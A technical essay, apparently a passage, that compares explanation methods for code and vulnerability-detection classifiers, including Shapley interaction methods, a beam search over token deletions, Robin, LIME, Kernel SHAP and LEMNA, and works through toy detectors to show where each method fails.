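### Has anyone tried this on code?

SPEX and ProxySPEX were developed on text and images, and the 54 datasets for ProxySHAP cover tables, images, language, graphs and image-text pairs, but not source code. Single-token Shapley scores have been used in vulnerability detection. *Toward Neurosymbolic Program Comprehension* (2025), for example, computes them for a defect classifier on 300 insecure and 300 secure snippets. Vitale and colleagues observe that most explanation techniques for code models still work on tokens or pieces of tokens.

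The nearest thing to a test of this on code uses units larger than tokens. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that complete code using snippets retrieved from other files. A snippet may be useless alone but decisive with another, as when one declares an interface and the other implements it. Ten snippets have 1,024 subsets, and running the model on all of them for every training example would have taken too much computation. *RepoShapley* therefore runs the model once per snippet and computes exact Shapley values for a formula that adds up the snippets' separate effects and passes the total through an S-shaped curve.

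This formula can represent redundancy, because the curve flattens as evidence accumulates, but not the interface example. A snippet with no effect alone has a weight of zero, so its Shapley value is also zero, even if it matters in combination with others. A later step runs the real model on some pairs and triples, but chooses them from the snippets that scored best alone. The reported gains in code completion are evidence that considering snippets as sets is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the method finds conjunctions.

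It is an open question whether interactions in code models are sparse enough for SPEX and its successors. They seem to be in language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* used the top 3% to 5% of interactions to reproduce, with little error, a model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found similar sparsity in many models on financial text and WikiText, and gives conditions under which to expect it. One is that the model's average response does not fall too sharply as more of the input is hidden. Code might well violate this condition, because a random mask hides about half the tokens, and what remains of a C function rarely parses.

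Unbalanced brackets can also produce a large interaction that has nothing to do with security. Suppose a detector outputs 0.2 for a valid line and 0.7 for one with unbalanced brackets, and consider the outer pair in `if ((n <= 64))`. Deleting one bracket raises the output to 0.7, but deleting both returns it to 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −1.0, while each bracket's Shapley value and the association are all 0. This interaction lacks the hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on, and in simulations Butler and colleagues found that their trees did worse on functions of this kind.

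### The case for a list of single tokens

Even a correct list of interactions may be a poor explanation. For example, 200 signed coefficients are little help to an analyst who wanted to avoid reading a 200-line function. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues call them "more difficult to parse" than single-feature scores.

The length of the list depends partly on which kinds of entry are allowed. If each entry applies only when all its tokens are present, the function with three unsafe copies needs seven entries: +0.8 for each call, −0.8 for each pair and +0.8 for the triple. Ten unsafe copies would need 1,023. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds a second kind of entry, which applies when any of its tokens is present, so one entry covers all ten copies. The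 shorter list is far easier to read, but the same outputs now have several correct descriptions, so two analysts could give different lists for one prediction and both be right. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) treats this ambiguity as unavoidable.

Interaction methods are unnecessary if token effects are nearly additive. ProxySPEX's own experiments give some support to this view, since SPEX matched the additive fit only when it had many queries. Some interactions also arise only from the scale used for the detector's output. Suppose a detector starts with a raw score of −1, adds 3 for each unsafe call, and converts the total to a probability with the usual logistic function. The probability is 0.27 with no calls, 0.88 with one and 0.99 with two, which gives an interaction of about −0.5. On the raw scores, the interaction is exactly zero. An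 analyst who sees only a probability p can recover such a detector's raw score as ln(p / (1 − p)), and it seems sensible to do this before looking for interactions. The interactions in the toy detectors are present on both scales.

One could then fit an additive model to the outputs on perturbed copies and use it if its R² on new copies is high enough, but the threshold would have to be strict. Over the four combinations of calls, the best additive fit to the "both" detector is −0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b, and the best fit to the "either" detector is 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b. The two fits have the same weights and the same R² of 0.67. An explanation can therefore predict two-thirds of the variation in a detector's output without showing whether fixing one call would clear the warning.

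## How does a search for token combinations work, and what did it find?

A slice of 100 tokens contains about 79 million sets of five tokens or fewer. That is too many to run a detector on, but a search can use the detector's output to choose which sets to try. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built such a search in *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching*. The group, which includes developers of VulDeePecker and SySeVR, used it to explain predictions on the kind of slices those two systems produce.

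### Growing a set of deletions

The method is a beam search, like the one Zhou and Shah used to build rankings. Here it builds sets of tokens to delete, and its goal is to change the label:

1. Delete each token of the slice in turn and run the detector on every shortened copy.
2. Sort the copies by how far the probability has moved towards the other label, and keep the best k.
3. From each of these k copies, delete one more token in every possible way, and run the detector again.
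4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a copy receives the other label or the number of deleted tokens reaches a fixed limit.

If k is 10 and the limit is five tokens, the search needs at most 100 + 10 · (99 + 98 + 97 + 96) = 4,000 queries for a 100-token slice, about 40 times as many as leave-one-out scoring.

The paper's pseudocode seems to sort the copies in the wrong direction for step 2. As written, it would keep the k copies whose labels are furthest from flipping. This is probably a misprint, because the results would be hard to obtain that way, but anyone who reimplements the method should check the sort.

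On the "both" detector, the search stops in the first round because deleting either call lowers the output to 0.1. On the "either" detector, no single deletion changes the output, so the search continues to a second round, which deletes both calls. The search looks for a small necessary set but cannot guarantee the smallest one, because both tokens of a better pair may have dropped out of the beam in the first round.

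This is a serious risk when tokens are perfectly redundant. If a slice contains the two calls of the "either" detector and 98 tokens that have no effect, all 100 deletions in the first round leave the output at 0.9, so the search has to choose ten of them arbitrarily. The chance that the ten include at least one of the calls is 1 − (90/100) · (89/99), or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, the second round never tries the right pair. The degree of token association would identify the pair, but computing it requires deleting both calls.

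Trained detectors are usually less flat than this. For example, the earlier detector starts from a raw score of −1, adds 3 for each unsafe call and converts the total to a probability. With two calls its output is 0.99, and deleting either one lowers it to 0.88. That small drop ranks both calls at the top in the first round, and deleting the second call as well lowers the output to 0.27. The search therefore works well for partly redundant tokens, whose separate effects are small but visible. It has little information to guide it when each token seems to have exactly no effect alone.

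### Searching for the way back

Once the label has flipped, Zou and colleagues run a second search from the shortened slice to restore the original label. In their worked example, the detector scores a slice at 0.01, or "not vulnerable". Deleting `&&` raises the score to 0.86, which flips the label to "vulnerable". Deleting `myString` and `HELLO_STRING` as well lowers the score to 0.28, which restores the "not vulnerable" label.

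The first search finds positive tokens, which supported the detector's original label, and the second finds negative tokens, which counted against it. Here `&&` is positive because it helped the slice pass as safe, and `myString` is negative because it was evidence of a vulnerability.

The second search can find evidence that leave-one-out scoring cannot. When the original score is 0.01, deleting a token can lower it by at most 0.01, so every token that points towards a vulnerability looks irrelevant. After the first search has raised the score to 0.86, deletions can lower it by much more.

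The "guard" detector shows the same thing in miniature. It outputs 0.9 for a risky call without a bounds check and 0.1 otherwise.

| Step | What remains | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Check and call | 0.1 | Not vulnerable |
| First search deletes the check | Call | 0.9 | Vulnerable |
| Second search deletes the call | Neither | 0.1 | Not vulnerable |

Leave-one-out scoring gave the call a score of 0 and so missed its connection with the check. In the two searches, the check comes out positive and the call negative, which fairly describes how the detector works. The searches also show the order in which the tokens matter, since the call raises the score only when it is unguarded.

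To give each token an importance score, one has to divide the change in the output among the tokens deleted. The simplest rule is an equal split. When the original label is "not vulnerable", this is

share of each token = (score after − score before) / number of tokens deleted

The share is (0.86 − 0.01) / 1 = +0.85 for `&&` and (0.28 − 0.86) / 2 = −0.29 each for `myString` and `HELLO_STRING`. Zou and colleagues report −0.31 for `myString`, which covers two searches. The signs in the formula have to be reversed for a slice first labelled "vulnerable".

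A score such as −0.31 for `myString` may not reflect that token's own effect, because an equal split would give it the same score even if `HELLO_STRING` accounted for the whole change. The score also describes a slice from which `&&` has already been deleted, so it does not measure the effect of deleting `myString` from the original, where the output starts at 0.01 and cannot fall by 0.31.

Deleting `&&` usually leaves two conditions side by side, which is not valid C. Some of the jump to 0.86 may therefore come from the invalid syntax, and the second search starts from that broken code. An earlier hypothetical detector output 0.2 for a valid line and 0.7 for a line with unbalanced brackets. The first search could flip that detector's label by deleting one bracket of the outer pair in `if ((n <= 64))`, and the second could flip it back by deleting the other. The explanation would then list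 one bracket as evidence that the code is safe and the other as evidence that it is unsafe, although neither is relevant to security.

The replacement-based search in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* stops expanding a set of tokens once replacing them flips the prediction, since any larger set containing them would be a worse explanation. This is sensible if the aim is to give a developer a short edit to consider, but it means the search never reaches the tokens that would flip the prediction back.

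### From tokens to a rule

An analyst given a list of signed tokens still has to work out what they have in common, so Zou and colleagues add a step that turns the tokens into a rule. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) classifies the result as a rule-based explanation, a format used in about a fifth of the 108 studies it covers.

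The search begins by adding type-preserving noise, which means replacing important tokens with others of the same kind. The method then runs the detector on the altered slices and fits a regression tree to the outputs. A regression tree predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the detector's average output for the altered slices that reached it.

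For the guard detector, a perfect tree would need two questions:

- Is the check intact? If so, predict 0.1.
- If not, is the call intact? Predict 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it is not.

This tree contains the whole interaction without a separate coefficient for the pair, and it is easier to read than a list of such coefficients. However, it covers only the tokens that the search selected, so it cannot recover a token that the beam search dropped.

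The search deletes tokens and this stage replaces them, so their results for a token can also differ, as they did for the `<=` in the `memcpy` line. If a token that the search ranked highly has no role in the tree, the search may have been wrong, or the replacements may have been too similar to the original.

A human expert then summarises the tree using the program dependency graph, which records the data and control dependencies between statements. One resulting rule concerns a call to `recv` in a `for` loop. `recv` reads data from a network connection, so an attacker may control what it returns. Reading such data repeatedly can be dangerous if nothing limits the total, but many safe programs also read a long message in pieces.

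A tree fitted to altered tokens can show that the output depends on `recv` and on `for`, but the word "in" in the rule also relies on the dependency graph, which shows that the loop controls the call. The expert combines these two facts, and the detector may have learned something simpler, such as that the two words often appear in the same vulnerable slice. A direct test would compare programs that call `recv` inside a loop with programs that contain the same tokens but call it before the loop. If the detector gave both groups the same scores, the rule would be wrong about the detector even though it describes the programs accurately.

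Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the fidelity of the rules. Their fidelity results apply to the selected tokens, before the tree and the expert turn them into rules. This gap is important because they expect experts to use the rules when deciding whether to accept or reject a detector's output. Readers are also more likely to generalize from a rule than from a token score. "`recv` in a `for` loop" sounds like a statement about the detector in general, but the evidence comes from perturbed copies of particular slices.

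### How well the selected tokens did

Zou and colleagues explained two detectors, one recurrent and one convolutional. Their main deletion test removed five tokens from each slice. On the recurrent detector, 29.4% of the slices kept their original label when the search chose the tokens, compared with an average of 53.7% when the other explanation methods chose them.

The difference is large, but the test is circular here because the search looks for exactly the deletions that score well on it. The average of 53.7% also combines strong and weak competitors, so it does not show the margin over the best one.

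For 29.4% of slices, the search did not find five deletions that flipped the label. These predictions may depend on many tokens that can replace one another, or the beam may have dropped the tokens that mattered. Telling which is the case would require a wider beam or a higher deletion limit. In either case, a list of five tokens does not fully explain these predictions.

The second test compares a detector fine-tuned on intact code with one fine-tuned without the important tokens. It measures their agreement with an F1 score that treats one detector's labels as the correct answers for the other. A lower score is better, because removing important tokens should make the detectors disagree.

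| Method that chose the tokens | Agreement F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Search for combinations | 44.66 |
| Kernel SHAP | 74.59 |
| LEMNA | 83.24 |

Two unrelated detectors that each flag 45% of all slices would have an agreement F1 of 45%. A score of 44.66 therefore suggests that removing the tokens found by the search badly disrupted what the second detector learned.

This result is less circular than the deletion test, since the search never trains a detector. But a low score can arise either because the remaining code lacks information or because a detector trained on it learned a misleading pattern. For example, a vulnerable slice might have an unchecked copy in one place and a sound bounds check in another. If the explanation removes the copy, the remaining code contains a sound check but is still labeled "vulnerable". After enough examples like this, a detector may learn that bounds checks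 are a sign of vulnerability, and it will then disagree with the first detector. This is especially likely when an explanation removes exactly the evidence for each label.

That would still show that the tokens were relevant to the label. But the size of the gap would be hard to interpret, because randomly deleting the same number of tokens removes some evidence both for and against the label and misleads the detector much less.

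Zou and colleagues also ran a small study with eight students, who may not represent the security analysts who would use such a tool. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that such a study can show whether people find the explanations convincing, but not whether the explanations are faithful.

### Combinations or signs?

The method differs from leave-one-out scoring mainly in that it deletes tokens in combination and separates positive from negative tokens. Zou and colleagues removed each feature in turn to measure its contribution. The table gives the improvement in agreement F1, in percentage points, from including each one.

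| Feature | Recurrent detector | Convolutional detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting tokens in combination | 16.02 | 2.50 |
| Separating positive from negative tokens | 48.71 | 16.71 |

Combinations helped on both detectors, but the signs helped about three times as much as combinations on the recurrent detector and nearly seven times as much on the convolutional one. A 2.50-point difference could be chance variation between training runs. The 16.02-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from one detector.

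If 44.66 is the right starting point for the recurrent figures, a rough calculation gives the version without combinations a score of about 60.7. That is about 14 points better than Kernel SHAP, or roughly half of the full method's lead. By the same calculation, the version without signs scored about 93.4, which is worse than both Kernel SHAP and LEMNA.

The `&&` example shows why signs matter in this kind of test. Deleting `&&` alone raises the score from 0.01 to 0.86, but deleting all three important tokens raises it only to 0.28, which leaves the label unchanged. A list ranked by absolute importance would include all three, so their effects would largely cancel out and the test would record a failure even though the search had found the right tokens.

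Signs therefore help partly because they match the explanation to the test. The tests give higher scores for moving the detector away from its original label, so an explanation that also removes evidence against that label scores lower. An analyst may well want to see evidence both for and against the label, as long as the explanation separates the two.

Leave-one-out scores and the weights of a linear surrogate also have signs, so obtaining signs does not require a search for combinations. A fair comparison with Kernel SHAP and LEMNA has to use their signs and remove only the tokens that support the original label. Ranking their tokens by absolute weight would put them at the same disadvantage that made the search lose 48.71 points.

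The 16.02 and 2.50 measure how much the beam search gained from combinations, which may differ from how much token interactions matter to each detector. A search that misses perfectly redundant tokens will underestimate their importance. The ablation therefore can't establish whether a recurrent network, which carries information along the whole slice, combines distant tokens more than a convolutional network, which looks at short windows. The signed search also needs its second stage to find many negative tokens at all, so the two features are not entirely separate.

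There is evidence for token combinations, but less than for signs. Reporting supporting and opposing tokens separately is probably the improvement that takes the least compute, so it makes sense to do that before running thousands of queries to search for combinations.

### Later tests on other code classifiers

Few people seem to have tested the search since. Cheng and colleagues call it innovative and include both VulDeePecker and SySeVR among the detectors they study, but they don't include the search among the ten explanation methods they compare. Replication is rare in the field. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* found only one replication among its 108 studies. About 68% of the studies had an accessible replication package, and about 60% compared their method with no baseline, so Zou and colleagues did better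 than most by testing against several.

The most informative later use of the search is in *Robin*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own method. This is not an independent replication, because at least four of them also worked on the original, and neither of their classifiers detects vulnerabilities. One identifies which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ file, with 88% accuracy, and the other identifies which of 104 problems a C program solves, with 97% accuracy.

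Robin trains a separate network to select important features, so that explaining a new program takes a single pass. During training, a second network learns to classify programs from the selected features, and a third learns to classify them from the remaining features. The selecting network learns to choose features that raise the second network's accuracy and lower the third's.

Li and colleagues measured fidelity by keeping only the selected features (ten for Robin) and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. They did this with the original classifier and with a new one trained on the selected features. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

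| Method | Authorship: original classifier | Authorship: retrained | Problem solved: original classifier | Problem solved: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 0.5 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| LEMNA | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Search for combinations | 33.3 | 69.6 | 18.8 | 31.6 |
| Robin | 13.7 | 92.7 | 20.7 | 83.7 |

These figures are useful evidence for the search because they measure whether the features are sufficient, while the search looks for necessary ones. On the authorship classifier, the features it found preserved a third of the predictions, compared with 2% for random features. The improvement over random was much smaller on the other classifier, from about 10% to 19%.

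The columns for retrained classifiers favour Robin, which learns to select features that work well for a newly trained network. With the original authorship classifier, the search did considerably better than Robin, but that advantage depended on the network's design. When Li and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers with convolutional ones, the two methods scored almost the same, at 40.5% and 40.7%. With a plain feed-forward network, the search scored 20% and Robin 63%.

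LIME and LEMNA did worse than random selection in several columns. Li and colleagues attribute this to the complicated decision boundaries of classifiers with many classes. Another possible cause is too few perturbed copies for the number of features, about 800 for the authorship classifier. Results worse than random call for caution about the settings, and they make these two methods weak baselines here.

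Li and colleagues then rewrote programs without changing their behavior, kept the versions that received the same label as the original, and compared the explanations for the original and rewritten programs. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. They also timed each method.

| Method | Similarity: authorship | Similarity: problem solved | Seconds: authorship | Seconds: problem solved |
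|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.10 | 62 | 111 |
| LEMNA | 0.02 | 0.05 | 17 | 44 |
| Search for combinations | 0.37 | 0.39 | 166 | 243 |
| Robin | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

Two lists of ten features with a similarity of 0.37 share about five features. In one example, Li and colleagues renamed the variables in a program that compares two strings. The classifier gave the same answer, but only one of the search's five top-ranked features stayed on the list.

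They treat such changes as a defect of the explanation, but the test doesn't establish that. The original and renamed programs received the same label, but the classifier may have used different features for each, particularly if it is sensitive to names. A faithful explanation would then have to change. High similarity doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, since a method that always selected the same ten features would have a perfect similarity of 1 and explain nothing. Robin's training includes a term that rewards similar explanations, but removing it lowered the authorship score only from 0.93 to 0.92, so most of Robin's stability must have another source.

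Some of the search's instability probably comes from its many near-ties. If two tokens have almost the same effect in the first round, a small change to the program can reverse their order and lead the beam to a different set. This could happen even if the classifier used both tokens the same way before and after the change. Running the search several times with slightly different beams would show how many of its choices are arbitrary.

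Li and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the search, also object that perturbation methods in general, including the search, have an out-of-distribution problem.

Running time is a practical obstacle for the search, which took two to three times as long as LIME and about six to ten times as long as LEMNA. At 166 seconds each, explaining 10,000 files one after another would take 19 days. Robin's times exclude training its networks, which has to be done once for every classifier. Its selecting network also reuses part of the classifier's structure, so an outside auditor who can only send code to a remote detector could run the search but not Robin. Three or four minutes of computation may be acceptable for a single warning that an analyst is about to spend an hour on.

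## Can a simple surrogate model follow a non-linear decision boundary?

LIME and LEMNA, which did worse than random selection in several of Robin's tests, are both surrogate methods. In LIME's surrogate, each token adds or subtracts a fixed amount. LEMNA is meant for classifiers whose decision boundary bends close to the input, and its paper reports much higher fidelity than LIME's. Whether LEMNA can follow such a bend depends on the details of the fit, which are easier to see in LIME.

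### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. For a program of n tokens, it works as follows:

1. Give each token a switch zⱼ, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is missing.
2. Make many copies of the program with random tokens switched off.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability M(copy).
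4. Give each copy a weight π, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear function, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π · (M(copy) − g(z))².
6. Report the coefficients wⱼ as the explanation, usually after limiting the fit to a small number of tokens.

How local this is depends on steps 2 and 4. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default settings for text. LIME first picks the number of words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words at random. The weight of a copy depends only on the fraction t that is missing:

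π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) )

With the default bandwidth ν of 0.25, a copy missing a quarter of its tokens has a weight of 0.87, and one missing half still has a weight of 0.50. This is a very wide neighbourhood for code, since half of a C function is rarely a valid program. If LIME makes 500 copies of a 100-token slice, only about five will lack exactly one token.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the perturbed copies, then showing users the estimate and using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. Their definition allows decision trees as well as linear functions, but they left choosing between kinds of surrogate to future work.

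### Kernel SHAP is the same fit with other weights

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the change in the model's output among the tokens. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one can compute them with LIME's regression by changing the weights and dropping the limit on the number of tokens. A copy that keeps s of the n tokens gets the weight

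π = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of n. The weight is infinite for the full program and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states these as two hard constraints on the regression. It also notes that a real run samples only a small share of the 2ⁿ copies, so the result is an estimate.

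These weights are not local in LIME's sense, because in a 100-token slice, a copy that keeps a single token counts as much as one that lacks a single token. Both count far more than any copy with half its tokens. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's weights with these significantly changes how the regression divides non-linear effects among features. Lundberg and Lee reasonably call LIME's weights heuristic. They derive their own weights from the properties they require of a fair division, but those properties don't include accurately predicting what happens when an analyst deletes two tokens.

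### Fitting the four toy cases

The toy detectors show what a linear model can and cannot represent. With all four cases weighted equally, the regression gives the additive fits from earlier, 0.3 + 0.4a + 0.4b for "either" and −0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b for "both". The table compares these fits with the detectors' outputs.

| Calls present | "Either" detector | Its line | "Both" detector | Its line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
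| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Each line is off by 0.2 in every case, so the RMSE is 0.2 for both detectors. The lines differ only in their constants, which a heat map over the code cannot show. Kernel SHAP removes that difference too, because its constraints give both detectors the same line, 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b. That line is exact when both calls or neither are present, and off by 0.4 when only one is present.

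A decision tree with two splits fits each detector exactly:

- "Either": if A is present, predict 0.9. If not, predict 0.9 if B is present and 0.1 if it is missing.
- "Both": if A is missing, predict 0.1. If not, predict 0.9 if B is present and 0.1 if it is missing.

An analyst can see from the first tree that fixing call A leaves the warning in place, and from the second that fixing A clears it. So a simple surrogate can follow a non-linear boundary if it has the right form and few tokens are involved. With a hundred tokens, the tree-fitting algorithm has to find the two relevant ones, and each split leaves fewer copies for choosing the next.

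### Why a smaller neighbourhood doesn't cure this

For continuous inputs, the usual remedy is to sample closer to the input, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the effect on tabular data. For a neural network trained on diabetes data, LIME's RMSE was 0.242 at its default neighbourhood width and 0.018 at the narrowest width they tried.

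A token is either present or missing, so the smallest possible step is one whole token. The effect of switching a single token on or off is always linear, because a straight line passes through any two points. When the only perturbation is switching tokens on and off, "locally non-linear" can therefore only mean that tokens interact.

Narrowing the neighbourhood makes the fit look better by excluding the copies on which the interaction shows. Suppose the three cases with at least one call present have a weight of 1, and the weight of the case with neither call shrinks from 1 to 0:

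| Weight of "neither" | Coefficients, "either" | Coefficients, "both" | Weighted RMSE | "Either" line's prediction for "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the last row the error is zero and the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. The surrogate for the "either" detector is perfectly faithful in its tiny neighbourhood, but it gives both calls a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.9 for a snippet that scores 0.1. Narrowing the neighbourhood helps by giving the two detectors different coefficients, but it also removes redundant tokens from the explanation, which was the original problem with deleting one token at a time.

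A narrow bandwidth also leaves few useful samples. With 500 copies of a 100-token slice and a bandwidth of 0.05, copies missing more than a fifth of their tokens have weights below about 0.11, which leaves roughly 100 useful copies to estimate 100 coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires increases with d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. This worst-case bound is extremely large even at the default bandwidth, so it's a poor guide to how many copies one needs in practice, but it is right that more distinct words and narrower bandwidths require more copies.

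They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction when ν was about 0.1 and in favour of it when ν was above 0.2.

### How LEMNA works

Guo and colleagues built LEMNA for security classifiers because they thought two of LIME's assumptions often fail there. LIME assumes that the decision boundary near the input is linear and that features act independently. LEMNA uses a mixture of linear regressions to approximate a non-linear boundary, and a fused lasso penalty to account for dependence between features.

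The mixture describes the classifier's output y on a perturbed copy x as coming from one of K lines, with some noise:

y ~ π₁ · N(β₁·x, σ₁²) + … + π_K · N(β_K·x, σ_K²)

Here β_k is the list of coefficients of line k, σ_k² is the variance of the noise around it, and N is the normal distribution. The mixing weight π_k is the share of copies that belong to line k. It is a different quantity from LIME's weight π.

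Fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ within each line:

|β_k2 − β_k1| + |β_k3 − β_k2| + … ≤ S

A small S makes neighbouring coefficients closer in value, so a phrase such as "not worth the price" tends to enter the explanation as a unit. A large S has almost no effect.

Nobody knows in advance which copy belongs to which line, so LEMNA estimates the lines and the memberships in turn. This procedure is called expectation maximization:

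1. Switch off random features of the input to make N copies, and run the classifier on each.
2. Start with a guess at the K lines, their variances and their mixing weights.
3. Estimate how likely each copy is to belong to each line. The likelihood is high if the line's prediction for the copy is close to the classifier's output.
4. Refit each line to the copies assigned to it, subject to the fused lasso limit, and update the variances and mixing weights.
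5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the lines stop changing.
6. Choose the one line that best approximates the boundary near the original input, and rank the features by its coefficients.

Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six lines. An explanation took about ten seconds.

### What LEMNA reported

LEMNA was tested on two tasks. In the first, a recurrent network takes up to 200 bytes of a compiled program and predicts which byte starts a function. Four of these networks were trained, one for each compiler optimization level from O0 to O3. In the second, a feed-forward network predicts whether a PDF file is malicious. All five classifiers were at least 98.6% accurate.

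The table gives the RMSE between the classifier's probability and the surrogate's at the explained inputs.

| Classifier | LIME | LEMNA | LIME's error divided by LEMNA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.178 | 0.010 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.153 | 0.020 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.153 | 0.011 | 13.5 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.175 | 0.011 | 15.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.118 | 0.026 | 4.5 |

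Guo and colleagues describe the difference as an order of magnitude, which is right for three of the five classifiers but overstates it for the PDF classifier.

The selected features also did well in tests that don't use the surrogate's predictions. Removing the top five bytes, or 2.5% of the length of the longest sequences, left at most 25% of function-start predictions with their original label. Removing 25 bytes at O0 left 5.8%. Keeping only the top five bytes and filling the rest at random preserved the label in 85% to 90% of cases. LEMNA beat LIME and random selection in all three label tests, and on the PDF classifier LIME was no better than random.

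Many of the explanations also agree with what reverse engineers know. Compilers often pad the space before a function with the do-nothing byte `90`, and LEMNA ranked a `90` just before the function as the main reason for one correct detection. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible, though it would be odd if a 99% accurate network did not use such a reliable cue.

Guo and colleagues then used the explanations to repair the classifiers. For each error, they replaced the five most misleading features with random values and added the results to the training data. At O2, missed functions fell from 107 to 59 and false detections from 129 to 62. However, the errors seem to come from the same test set they used to measure the improvement, so the retrained network was probably trained on altered copies of its test inputs. They also report no comparison with replacing randomly chosen features.

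### The average of several lines is a line

The argument for LEMNA is that a mixture of enough lines can approximate almost any boundary. This is true of some mixtures, but the mixing weights in LEMNA's formula are constants. The average output that the mixture predicts for x is therefore

π₁(β₁·x) + … + π_K(β_K·x) = (π₁β₁ + … + π_Kβ_K)·x

The right-hand side is a single linear function whose coefficients are averages of the K lists. The average prediction of a mixture with constant weights is therefore linear, however many lines the mixture contains. For it to bend, the weights would have to change with x, so that different lines apply in different regions.

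Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, a companion paper with the same first author, justify mixtures by their ability to approximate any probability density. This property is weaker than it sounds, because a density can correctly describe three-quarters of the copies as scoring 0.9 and a quarter as scoring 0.1 without showing which copies received which score.

Any advantage over a single line must therefore come from step 3, which assigns copies to lines. The appendix to LEMNA gives the formula for the probability that copy i belongs to line k:

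membership = π_k · N(yᵢ | β_k·xᵢ, σ_k²) / (the sum of the same expression over all K lines)

The classifier's output yᵢ is part of this formula. The assignment uses the answer that the surrogate is supposed to predict.

The toy detectors show what follows. Take two lines, 0.1 + 0.8a and 0.1 + 0.8b:

| Calls present | 0.1 + 0.8a | 0.1 + 0.8b | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
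| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In every row, the "either" and "both" detectors each match at least one of the two lines exactly, so the same lines fit both detectors with no error if the line is chosen after seeing the output. The "either" detector always matches the higher line and the "both" detector the lower. The choice of line contains all the information about how the calls combine, and LEMNA's explanation leaves it out. The explanation is one of the two lines, so it names only call A or only call B, whichever detector it explains. If the mixing weights are equal, the average of the lines is 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b, the same result as Kernel SHAP.

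LEMNA can legitimately use the classifier's output at x to pick a line, because that output is already known and an explanation of x needs only the part of the surrogate near x. Sorting the perturbed copies can also produce a cleaner line. Suppose a detector outputs 0.1 for any slice with more than half its tokens missing, and otherwise adds up evidence from single tokens. LIME has to fit one line to both kinds of copy. A mixture can fit a flat line to the badly damaged copies and a second line to the rest. This would improve the explanation even though the mixture's average remains linear.

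Sorting by output can also hide a call's importance. A copy may score 0.1 because the decisive call is missing, and if such copies go to the flat line too, the other line is fitted without the evidence that the call matters. This can happen with the toy detectors. Two constant lines, one at 0.9 and one at 0.1, fit all four cases of either detector exactly, and the line chosen for the original snippet then gives both calls a coefficient of zero.

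A safer design groups inputs by their location. In *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026) use several simple models, each applying within some distance of a reference point. The input determines which model applies, so the output isn't needed to choose one. They prove error bounds for linear classification and linear regression. Their mixture is meant to replace an opaque model, so using it to explain one would take further work.

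### Which prediction did the error measure?

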